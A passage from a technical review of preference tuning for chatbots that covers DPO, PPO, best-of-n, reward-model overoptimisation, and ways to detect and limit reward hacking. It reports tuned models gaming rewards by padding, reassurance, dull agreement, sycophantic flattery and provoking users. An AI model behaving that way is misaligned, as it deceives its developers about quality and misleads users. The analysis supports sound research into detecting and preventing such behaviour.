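| Log-probability, original model | −20.0 | −18.0 |
| Log-probability, current model | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Change | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The difference between the two changes is 1.5, and multiplying by β gives 0.15. Since σ(0.15) = 0.537, the loss is −ln 0.537 ≈ 0.62. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss has fallen even though the preferred reply is still less probable than the other.

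Each update makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In the example, the update's weight is σ(−0.15) = 0.46, and it would be 0.12 if the 0.15 were 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the preferred reply's log-probability had fallen by 2.0 and the rejected reply's by 3.5, the loss would again be 0.62, even though the preferred reply would be e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than before. The lost probability would have moved to replies outside the pair, which nobody has compared.

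The labels can come from people or from a reward model that scores two sampled replies. Either way, the labels don't show how much better one reply is than the other.

### When each method uses the reward model

| Method | When the reward model scores replies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Whenever the system answers | *n* replies and *n* scores per answer |
| PPO | Throughout training | Generating replies during training, with about four models in memory |
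| DPO | Before training, if at all | Creating the pairs once, then training with two models |

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, ordinary DPO trains on pairs of responses from the original model, which become less relevant as the model changes. Online DPO generates and labels new pairs during training, so it needs much of the computation that PPO does.

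Nie and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO in a randomised test on real users, using the same starting model and training data for both. Engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, was 1.52% higher with GRPO. They think GRPO benefits from using the scores of all the replies it generates, whereas DPO uses only which reply in a pair ranked higher.

The choice of training conversations had a larger effect. When Nie and colleagues trained on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot rather than earlier ones, breadth rose by 1.6% and engagement depth, meaning activity among users who were active at all, rose by 10.6%. They still used ordinary DPO before reinforcement learning to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems. These tests measured how much people used the chatbots, which is an imperfect sign of how good they found the conversations.

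### An early attempt with implicit rewards

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tried to improve chatbots without asking people for labels. They collected 45,179 exchanges between users and more than 40 chatbots, and calculated rewards from signals such as positive sentiment and laughter in the user's messages. They chose these signals from 30 candidates, keeping those that were higher for replies users had upvoted. The chatbot was trained offline, so it learned only from this fixed collection and never tried out new replies. A KL penalty kept it close to a pretrained language model.

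Eighty crowd workers then chatted with the resulting models and rated them on five seven-point scales. The best version with the combined reward scored 12.2 in total, against 10.2 for an established offline method and 8.7 for a version without the penalty. The original chatbot, before any reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. The tuned chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users, as they had been trained to do, but their ratings were lower. Jaques and colleagues found more repetition in the tuned models and suspect that the small dataset had confined them to a narrow range of conversations. When they trained on one signal at a time, a penalty on repetition gave the best total, 15.5, still no better than the original.

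### Twelve impression scores and 48 tuned models

Yoshida and colleagues optimised two Japanese chat models with 7 billion parameters each, CyberAgent's calm2-7b-chat ("calm") and rinna's youri-7b-chat ("youri"). They tuned each model separately for each of the twelve impression scores, once with PPO and once with DPO, for a total of 48 runs. For DPO, they generated two replies to each conversation with the model being tuned and used the reward model to choose the preferred one.

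The automatic evaluation used two measures. One was the reward model's score for the tuned model's replies. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising a reply of *n* tokens is to the original chat model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \pi_0(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the original model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Yoshida and colleagues used perplexity to measure fluency, although a fluent but unusual reply also has a high perplexity.

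For the human evaluation, one rater per impression score judged 100 items. Each item had one reply from each of the original, PPO and DPO models. The rater gave each reply a naturalness score from 1 to 5 and ranked the three by how strongly they conveyed the target impression, with ties allowed. Raters were instructed to ignore naturalness when ranking. The table lists results in the order original / PPO / DPO. Higher rewards and lower ranks are better.

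| Scale | calm, reward | calm, mean rank | youri, reward | youri, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 5.74 / 5.74 / 6.50 | 1.76 / 1.75 / 1.84 | 5.43 / 5.29 / 5.91 | 1.62 / 1.58 / 1.59 |
| Attentiveness | 5.03 / 5.03 / 5.66 | 1.95 / 1.85 / 1.55 | 4.85 / 4.76 / 5.17 | 2.01 / 1.84 / 1.50 |
| Consistency | 4.38 / 4.38 / 4.93 | 1.91 / 1.85 / 1.69 | 4.01 / 4.04 / 4.46 | 1.48 / 1.66 / 1.50 |
| Ease | 6.71 / 6.70 / 7.24 | 1.74 / 1.68 / 2.01 | 6.60 / 6.22 / 6.96 | 1.73 / 2.00 / 1.90 |
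| Empathetic | 4.77 / 4.80 / 5.17 | 2.19 / 1.84 / 1.44 | 4.82 / 4.85 / 5.13 | 1.97 / 1.80 / 1.63 |
| Emotion | 4.62 / 4.62 / 5.32 | 2.07 / 1.82 / 1.47 | 4.44 / 4.54 / 5.02 | 1.80 / 1.79 / 1.68 |
| Enjoyability | 5.32 / 5.33 / 5.93 | 2.33 / 1.82 / 1.57 | 5.21 / 5.18 / 5.54 | 2.00 / 1.76 / 1.76 |
| Humanness | 6.31 / 6.34 / 6.80 | 1.99 / 1.73 / 1.91 | 6.18 / 6.10 / 6.48 | 1.70 / 2.26 / 1.49 |
| Personality | 6.00 / 6.02 / 6.59 | 2.14 / 1.82 / 1.36 | 5.83 / 5.82 / 6.37 | 2.01 / 1.71 / 1.58 |
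| Respeak | 4.81 / 4.85 / 5.46 | 2.15 / 1.79 / 1.80 | 4.68 / 4.65 / 5.10 | 1.87 / 1.82 / 1.51 |
| Topic | 4.92 / 4.92 / 5.53 | 1.97 / 1.82 / 1.86 | 4.75 / 4.93 / 5.23 | 1.77 / 1.85 / 1.36 |
| Trust | 4.29 / 4.29 / 4.76 | 2.10 / 1.87 / 1.56 | 4.07 / 4.07 / 4.47 | 1.90 / 1.79 / 1.54 |

Counting the impression scores, out of twelve, on which each measure improved over the original model gives a clearer comparison:

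| Measure | calm, PPO | calm, DPO | youri, PPO | youri, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score rose | 5 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Mean human rank improved | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| "Win" above 50% | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Perplexity fell | 0 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| Naturalness rose | 9 | 11 | 2 | 6 |

DPO raised the reward score in all 24 cases, by an average of 0.5 points, and the mean human rank improved in 20 of them. The human raters therefore confirmed the direction of most of the gains. The reward score could not confirm this independently because the reward model was used in training.

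The exceptions are Ease for both chat models, Agency for calm and Consistency for youri. On Ease, calm's reward rose from 6.71 to 7.24 while its rank worsened from 1.74 to 2.01. The failure of both models on Ease suggests a weakness in the Ease reward. Youri's rank on Consistency worsened only from 1.48 to 1.50, a total of two places over 100 items.

The size of the reward gain also barely predicts the size of the improvement in human evaluation. Across the twelve scores, the correlation between DPO's gain in reward and its improvement in rank is −0.18 for calm and −0.09 for youri. For calm, Agency had the largest reward gain (0.76) but a worse rank, while Empathetic had the smallest gain (0.40) and one of the largest improvements in rank. Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the reward would have been a poor predictor of which tuned model people would like most.

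### PPO improved the rankings but not the reward

PPO left calm's reward almost unchanged: it was identical to two decimal places for six of the twelve impression scores and changed by at most 0.04 for the others. Yet the mean human rank improved on all twelve, with the largest improvement on Enjoyability, from 2.33 to 1.82. The smallest improvement, 0.01 on Agency, amounts to a difference of one place in one comparison, but the others are too consistent to dismiss so easily. For youri, the reward changed for eleven impression scores, and the human rank moved in the same direction for only four of them.

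PPO may have changed something that people notice but the reward model's scores don't reflect. The original and tuned replies could also have differed for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as the sampling settings. Ranking a second, independent set of replies from the original model alongside the others would have shown how large a difference arises without tuning.

Yoshida and colleagues also report "Win", the share of items on which a tuned reply ranked at least as high as the original. It counts ties as wins, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. If 30% of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, Win would be 65% with no overall preference. For youri on Consistency, PPO has a Win of 65% even though its mean rank is worse than the original's (1.66 against 1.48). Win exceeds 50% in 45 of the 48 runs, but mean rank improves in only 40.

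DPO had a better mean rank than PPO in 17 of 24 comparisons, and Yoshida and colleagues conclude that it was the better method. However, they ran PPO for two passes through the data and DPO for up to 120, and neither of their 2025 papers gives the strength of the KL penalty, β. PPO's small reward gains may therefore reflect too little training or a poor choice of β. Yoshida and colleagues also kept the DPO models with the lowest training loss, which may have overfitted after so many passes. Using a validation set to choose them would have been safer.

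### Naturalness and perplexity

Calm's naturalness rose in 11 of 12 DPO runs and 9 of 12 PPO runs. Its average rose from 2.47 to 2.74 with DPO and to 2.58 with PPO. Youri did not improve consistently. DPO left its average at about 2.0, and PPO lowered it from 2.08 to 1.80. Yoshida and colleagues' general conclusion that tuning improves naturalness therefore holds only for calm.

Even calm's replies were not very natural after tuning. Only two of the 48 tuned models scored above 3, the midpoint of the scale, which means neither natural nor unnatural in the Japanese instructions. The ratings are also noisy. The untuned Youri's replies averaged between 1.91 and 2.33 depending on which score's rater judged them, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in one run means little.

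Perplexity would have been a poor substitute for these ratings. It rose in all twelve of calm's PPO runs, which suggests worse fluency, but people rated nine of those models as more natural. The highest perplexity was 914, up from 22, for youri tuned with PPO for Ease. Its naturalness rating fell only from 1.97 to 1.77, about the same drop as in several runs where perplexity rose much less. DPO has an advantage on this measure because its training replies came from the original model, whose probabilities are used to calculate perplexity.

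The raters judged single replies in short written exchanges and never talked to the tuned models, although the twelve questions ask about a whole conversation. Such ratings cannot show repetition across turns, which is a concern because Yoshida and colleagues noticed that PPO drifted towards dull replies. The rankings show that people often preferred the tuned replies, but not that they would prefer a conversation with the tuned system.

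### Combining rewards for spoken dialogue

Yoshida and colleagues tuned each model for one quality at a time. A spoken system has to say something sensible in a clear voice and a suitable tone, so Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared training on one reward with training on several. Their system transcribes the user's speech, writes a reply as text and then speaks it. They generated ten candidate texts for each turn in a collection of telephone conversations, and ten spoken versions of each text, and built four sets of DPO pairs:

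- 51,100 pairs for meaning, based on a language model's rating of coherence and relevance and a check for repetition
- 32,000 pairs for audio quality, based on UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how natural speech sounds
- 61,000 pairs for intelligibility, based on the word error rate when a speech recogniser transcribes the reply
- 21,600 pairs for emotion, based on similarity to the emotion in the human speaker's actual reply

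In the last three sets, both replies in a pair had the same text, so training on them could improve the speech without changing the words. To combine rewards, Arora and colleagues trained on several sets together. In the table's single-reward row, each result comes from a model trained only for the quality being measured. Higher is better for the LLM judge and UTMOS, and lower is better for the other measures.

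| Training | LLM judge, 0–10 | Judged below 5 | UTMOS | Word error rate | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 10.2% | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One reward | 6.33 | 7.1% | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 8.5% | 2.85 | 1.0% | not reported |
| All four | 6.33 | 7.5% | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Each reward, used alone, improved the measure it targeted. Combining the rewards kept most of the gains in meaning and audio quality, and lowered the word error rate further than training on intelligibility alone. Pairs chosen for audio quality may also have taught the model to speak more clearly.

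These results all come from automatic metrics and single training runs, with no human listeners. UTMOS, the emotion measure and word error rate were used both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the result. The LLM judge in the evaluation was a smaller model from the same family as the one that labelled the pairs. The system also generated ten spoken versions of each reply and sent the one with the lowest word error rate. The untuned system did the same, so this step does not explain the improvement, but it makes the reported error rates lower than they would be for a single attempt.

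Arora and colleagues also applied DPO to a duplex system, which can listen and speak at the same time and produces speech in two-second blocks. They summed the blocks' log-probabilities so that a preference between two complete replies could train the model on every block. Word overlap with the human replies rose from 19.8 to 23.1, but the LLM judge's score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00.

Training on all four rewards made emotion worse. The resulting model had an average emotion rank of 3.00 among the five systems compared, behind the untuned model at 2.29. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for meaning favoured safe, generic replies with little emotion. In one example, the tuned model answered a story about a sister and a meatball sandwich with "Yeah, I know, I know." The data mixture may also have contributed, since only 13% of the pairs were for emotion, compared with 37% for intelligibility.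 Pooling the sets weights each quality by the number of pairs available for it, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this does not model the trade-offs between qualities. Developers could instead sample the sets in chosen proportions and ask listeners which balance they prefer.

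## Recognising when the reward model is being exploited

A rising reward score during tuning may mean that the replies are getting better, or only that they fit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through behaviour that people do not value. Overoptimisation means tuning past the point where quality, as people would judge it, starts to fall while the score keeps rising. The reward rises in all these cases, so developers need other measurements to tell them apart.

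### Why selection favours the reward model's errors

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The same problem arises with a reward model as soon as its scores are used to select replies. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n sampling to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the winner has usually overestimated it. Similarly, the highest-scoring reply is likely to be both better than average and overrated. If ten replies were equally good and the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winning reply would score 0.77 points above average without being any better.

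Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the reward score *m* is true quality *t* plus random error *e*. If *t* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a reply with score *m* is

$$\mathbb{E}[t\mid m]=\bar t+r^2(m-\bar m),\qquad r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

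If *r* is the correlation between the reward model's score and true quality, only a share *r*² of any gain in score reflects a gain in true quality. Tuning that raises the score by one point would therefore improve true quality by 0.64 points if *r* is 0.8, and by 0.20 points if *r* is 0.45.

This rule applies to a score with added noise. A reward model that minimises squared error already pulls its predictions towards the average, so on data like its training set a predicted gain of one point is worth about one point, even if the correlation is low. For the rule to hold, the correlation must also apply to replies to the same message and stay the same as the dialogue model changes.

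With noise of this kind, a higher score always means higher expected quality, because *r*² is positive. Harder tuning therefore still raises expected quality, though by less than hoped. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of reply.

Suppose a reward model scores 99 out of 100 replies perfectly, but the other contains a phrase it badly overrates. People would rate that reply two standard deviations below average, while the reward model scores it five above. Across all replies, the score still has a correlation of 0.79 with true quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 replies usually avoids the bad reply and improves quality by about 1.2 standard deviations. Picking from 100 selects a bad reply 63% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.35 standard deviations below the starting point. If the reward model's errors were random noise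 instead, with nearly the same correlation, quality would have kept rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this kind of failure on unusual replies, known as extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths the reward model has seen, and the model may keep scoring longer answers higher beyond that range, even if they are no longer better. They distinguish this from causal Goodhart, in which a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words does not make an answer informative.

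### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true quality changes as optimisation increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of replies to written instructions, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its replies with both the proxy and the gold model.

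The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the change in the gold score followed these formulas closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficient *a* determines how quickly quality improves at first, and *b* how quickly the reward model's errors undo the improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, this is *d* = 2, or 4 nats:

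| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, ten samples achieve 83% of the largest possible gain, and the peak is so flat that a developer who stopped at 1,000 samples would lose little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 was a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable for very small changes, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

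For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, this is a divergence of 7.4 nats. In the experiments, PPO moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A collection such as JTransformer-Eval, with 1,600 sessions, may therefore be too small, although its twelve ratings per session are not equivalent to pairwise comparisons. Optimising a 6-billion-parameter model improved the gold score less than optimising a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

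The main weakness is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human judges. The gold model belongs to the same model family as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment also cannot detect when the gold model overrates a reply. The prompts were instructions rather than conversations, so dialogue developers can look for curves of the same shape but should not expect the same values of *a* and *b*.

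### What later studies confirm and change

DPO does not use a reward model during training, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 chose the models' summaries over human ones. As KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well. With a weak KL constraint, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the related methods.

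This is partly because preference pairs leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined. If one person prefers reply A to B and another prefers B to A, DPO's loss is lowest when the two replies remain equally favoured. A model can reach the same minimum while almost never writing either reply and writing some unjudged reply C instead.

In the 2024 study, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs showed which models wrote better summaries. This is another reason to question Yoshida and colleagues' use of training loss to choose their DPO models.

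A fall in quality is common but not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, expected quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error. If a reward model adds the same constant to every score, it still ranks replies correctly, so selection does no damage.

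Researchers have now found this rise and fall in quality with reinforcement learning, DPO-type methods and best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it without relying on another model to judge quality, using best-of-n on school mathematics problems where the researchers could check whether each answer was correct. These findings support the broader point of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026). But the survey goes too far in calling the eventual decline a structural guarantee, because the theorem it cites allows for steady improvement.

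A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, using a larger judge as the gold standard. They then used these models as the reward in online DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writing model's gold rating reached a higher peak with judges that answered directly.

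One reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 83.2% of the fixed pairs. The writing model trained with it reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. With an untrained version of the judge, which was only 60.0% accurate, the rating at that stage was 542. Raychev and colleagues note that the two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Their gold standard is another model, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result supports checking quality throughout tuning, even when a reward model did well on a fixed test.

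### Dull agreement in the Japanese experiment

Yoshida and colleagues found that their reward model gave fairly high scores to replies that were natural but showed little of the quality they were supposed to convey. Many were dull, such as "Yes, that's right" or "I think that's good". In their Japanese paper, they add that PPO's output drifted towards such replies as training continued. They attribute this to naturalness influencing all the human ratings, which would let a reply score well on Emotion or Topic without showing any emotion or raising a topic.

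Another possible cause is that the earlier turns determine most of the score, so almost any inoffensive reply to a pleasant exchange scores well.

The drift does not match the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because the proxy reward did not clearly rise and quality did not generally fall. PPO barely changed the reward for one of the two chat models, and human rankings improved in most runs. The reward would stay flat if the dull replies scored about the same as the ones they replaced, and a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the drift. Yoshida and colleagues do not report how many replies were dull.

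Agreement can also be harmful when the user is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how raters may favour replies that affirm their own views, and how a reward model trained on their choices then scores agreement more highly. The resulting flattery, or sycophancy, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### A judge's score rose while people preferred none of the replies

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) describes a much clearer case of exploitation. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model generated 16 candidate replies for each turn, and an LLM judge compared them with the original reply. Each candidate could earn up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the original. The total was the reward. One version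 of the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and another answered directly.

The judge's score rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. Gandhi and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to real people's replies, and asked two annotators to compare 100 replies from each model with the real ones. The annotators did not know which replies were real, and they could call a tie.

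| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | −4.4 | no wins |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | no wins |
| Imitating real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning that helps predict real replies | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The fall in log-probability does not by itself show that the replies became worse. If tuning concentrates a model on fewer replies, the others become less probable, including the one a person actually gave, but the remaining replies could still be good. The human comparisons rule out that explanation here, because the untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons and the models trained on the judge's score won none.

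The trained models wrote long replies full of reassurance, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, perhaps because this gave them more chances to match the reference. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

The judge had looked acceptable beforehand. On 50 examples, scores from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated above 0.5 with human ratings of meaning and completeness. Gandhi and colleagues then chose a cheaper judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, partly because its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. These two correlations don't guarantee that the cheaper judge agrees with people. If both were exactly 0.5, its correlation with human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The tricks worked less well on Claude, so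 using it to score some of the output during training could have given an early warning.

Their alternative was to drop the judge and train the model to predict what people really said. Without reasoning, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies. With reasoning, the model writes several lines of thought *z* after reading the conversation *x*, and training maximises the average log-probability of the real reply *y* after them:

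$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\ln p(y\mid x,z)\big]\;\le\;\ln p(y\mid x)$$

Suppose one line of thought gives the real reply a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.005. The average of the two logarithms is −4.61, slightly below the logarithm of the average probability, −4.38. Raising the average logarithm therefore raises a lower limit on the logarithm of the average, which is harder to optimise directly. Training makes the more helpful line of thought more likely and makes the real reply more probable after either line of thought.

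This objective is difficult to exploit by padding, because it never scores a reply that the model has written. In the human comparisons, both versions scored close to 50%, the level at which people have no preference between the model's replies and the real ones. The difference between the two versions is too small to interpret with 100 conversations. The method only teaches a model to talk like the people in the data, who may not be especially trustworthy or enjoyable to talk to, so it cannot replace a reward for those qualities.

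### Longer conversations and more confrontational replies

Optimising for user reactions can also encourage unwanted behaviour. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million chatbot messages from BlenderBot's public deployment. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a message, such as whether the user would reply at all or write at least 20 words. For each new turn, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate messages, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted chance of the desired reaction.

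Crowd workers compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons the new system won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 identified controversial and unfriendly replies.

| Predicted reaction used for selection | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
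| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial messages and no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering. Selecting for long answers gave the best result in the human comparisons but also produced more unfriendly messages, a side effect that a preference test alone would have missed. Selecting for joyful answers reduced both controversial and unfriendly messages and still improved on the original.

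The evidence for increased unfriendliness is weaker than it looks in the table. The percentages are consistent with 200 replies per system, in which case the rise from 9.0% to 12.5% is seven replies and could easily be chance. The fall in controversial replies from 17.0% to 8.5% is harder to explain as chance. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time, but even a small error rate matters when the differences are a few percentage points. Best-of-20 is fairly mild optimisation, with a divergence of at most about 2 nats, and stronger tuning on the same signals might have larger effects.

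### Warning signs and how to measure them

The most direct check is to save several versions of the dialogue model during tuning and ask people to compare each one blindly with the original. If the reward rises from one version to the next but the win rate falls, the model is probably being overoptimised. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so this test detects only fairly large changes. Developers can use cheaper measurements throughout training and recruit people when one of those measurements changes.

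Developers can track the correlation between the reward and a trusted score on the latest replies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes this for a model that answers legal questions with checkable answers. During training, the reward rose but its correlation with correctness stayed near zero. By the end, accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

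By step 45 of 476, accuracy on a small test set had fallen from 50% to 33%, though the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007. A low divergence therefore does not rule out exploitation. In dialogue, the trusted score would have to come from a small sample of human ratings. The correlation between reward-model scores and human ratings can also fall because the tuned model's replies have become more alike, so developers should check whether the spread of the human ratings has narrowed.

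Reading the highest-scoring replies takes little effort and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an anecdote about a language model that, when optimised for positive sentiment, steered every text towards a wedding party. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. In the same paper, replies that exploited the reward produced distinctive patterns in the dialogue model's internal activations. These patterns could be used to detect exploitation automatically, but the published illustration covers only eight such replies and eight normal ones.

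The table lists further checks, each of which needs a baseline from the model before tuning:

| Warning sign | Measurement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Average reply length, and the correlation between length and reward | Some questions need longer answers |
| Dull or repeated replies | Share of output made up of the 20 most common replies, and repeated phrases within a session | Greetings and thanks repeat naturally |
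| Sycophancy | Give the same question with opposite user opinions and count how often the model agrees with both | Some questions have no correct answer |
| Provocation | Share of unfriendly or controversial replies, with a human check of the labels | Serious topics can be controversial |
| Loss of human-like variety | Log-probability of real replies that were not in the training data | It can fall while the replies remain good |
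| Overrated extremes | Ask people to compare the highest-scoring reply with one near the 90th percentile for the same message | The result may change as the model does |
| Reward model out of its range | Its agreement with new human choices between current replies | A small sample may miss rare errors |

The comparison with the 90th percentile is especially useful for best-of-n, because as *n* grows, the selected replies come from a narrower band at the top of the reward model's ranking. If people prefer replies slightly below the top, a larger *n* will probably make the system worse.

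## Limiting reward hacking during training

Developers can limit reward hacking by optimising less, by making the reward model harder to exploit, or by changing what earns a reward. People have rated models trained with KL penalties and with a reward based on a simulated user's wish to leave. The evidence for the other methods described here comes from other models acting as judges.

### Stopping early and penalising divergence

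The simplest countermeasure is to stop training before quality falls and keep the saved version that people like best. This saves computation but takes many human judgements, and chance makes the winner look better than it is. If five versions were all as good as the original and each was compared with it 200 times, the top scorer would win about 54% of its comparisons by chance. Running new comparisons for the chosen version removes this bias.

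A KL penalty instead reduces the reward as the model diverges from the original. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths in their PPO experiments, where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done.

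The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected, because the penalised objective favours changes that gain the most proxy reward per nat of divergence. But the extra reward brought no measurable gain in quality, so the proxy score became more misleading. Gao and colleagues therefore ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty, though they warn that the result could depend heavily on the training settings.

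Human ratings in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and in the chatbot experiment by Jaques and colleagues suggest that some penalty is better than none. These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the runs without a penalty may have gone on too long.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a clearer benefit from a penalty in four newer language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's replies to the original's. This win rate fell markedly late in training without a penalty, but with one it held steady, though it improved only modestly. The baselines they list do not include an unpenalised run stopped at its peak, so it is unclear whether the penalty does more than early stopping.

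### Several reward models and fresh ratings

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models trained separately. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a cautious rule can lower the reward. Here are two invented replies and three ways of combining their scores:

| Reply | Scores from three reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
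| A | 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 9.5, 8.5, 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

B scores higher under the plain average, while A scores higher under the other two rules. Three reward models need about three times the computation of one. WARM, a related method, averages the models' parameters into a single reward model, which avoids most of the extra computation for scoring, although developers still have to train all the models.

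An ensemble of reward models cannot reveal errors that all its members share. If people preferred the longer reply in most of the training pairs, every model may score long replies too highly, and the models' agreement will make those scores look reliable.

New human ratings can correct shared errors. Developers pause the tuning, ask people to rate replies from the current dialogue model, and retrain the reward model on both old and new ratings. Ratings of the highest-scoring replies are especially useful because optimisation will make similar replies more common. The drawback is that developers have to repeat the rating and retraining each time the dialogue model has changed substantially.

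Gao and colleagues provide some indirect support for adding labels for replies written during tuning, although they did not test this. Training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score after optimisation, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

### Filtering out irrelevant details

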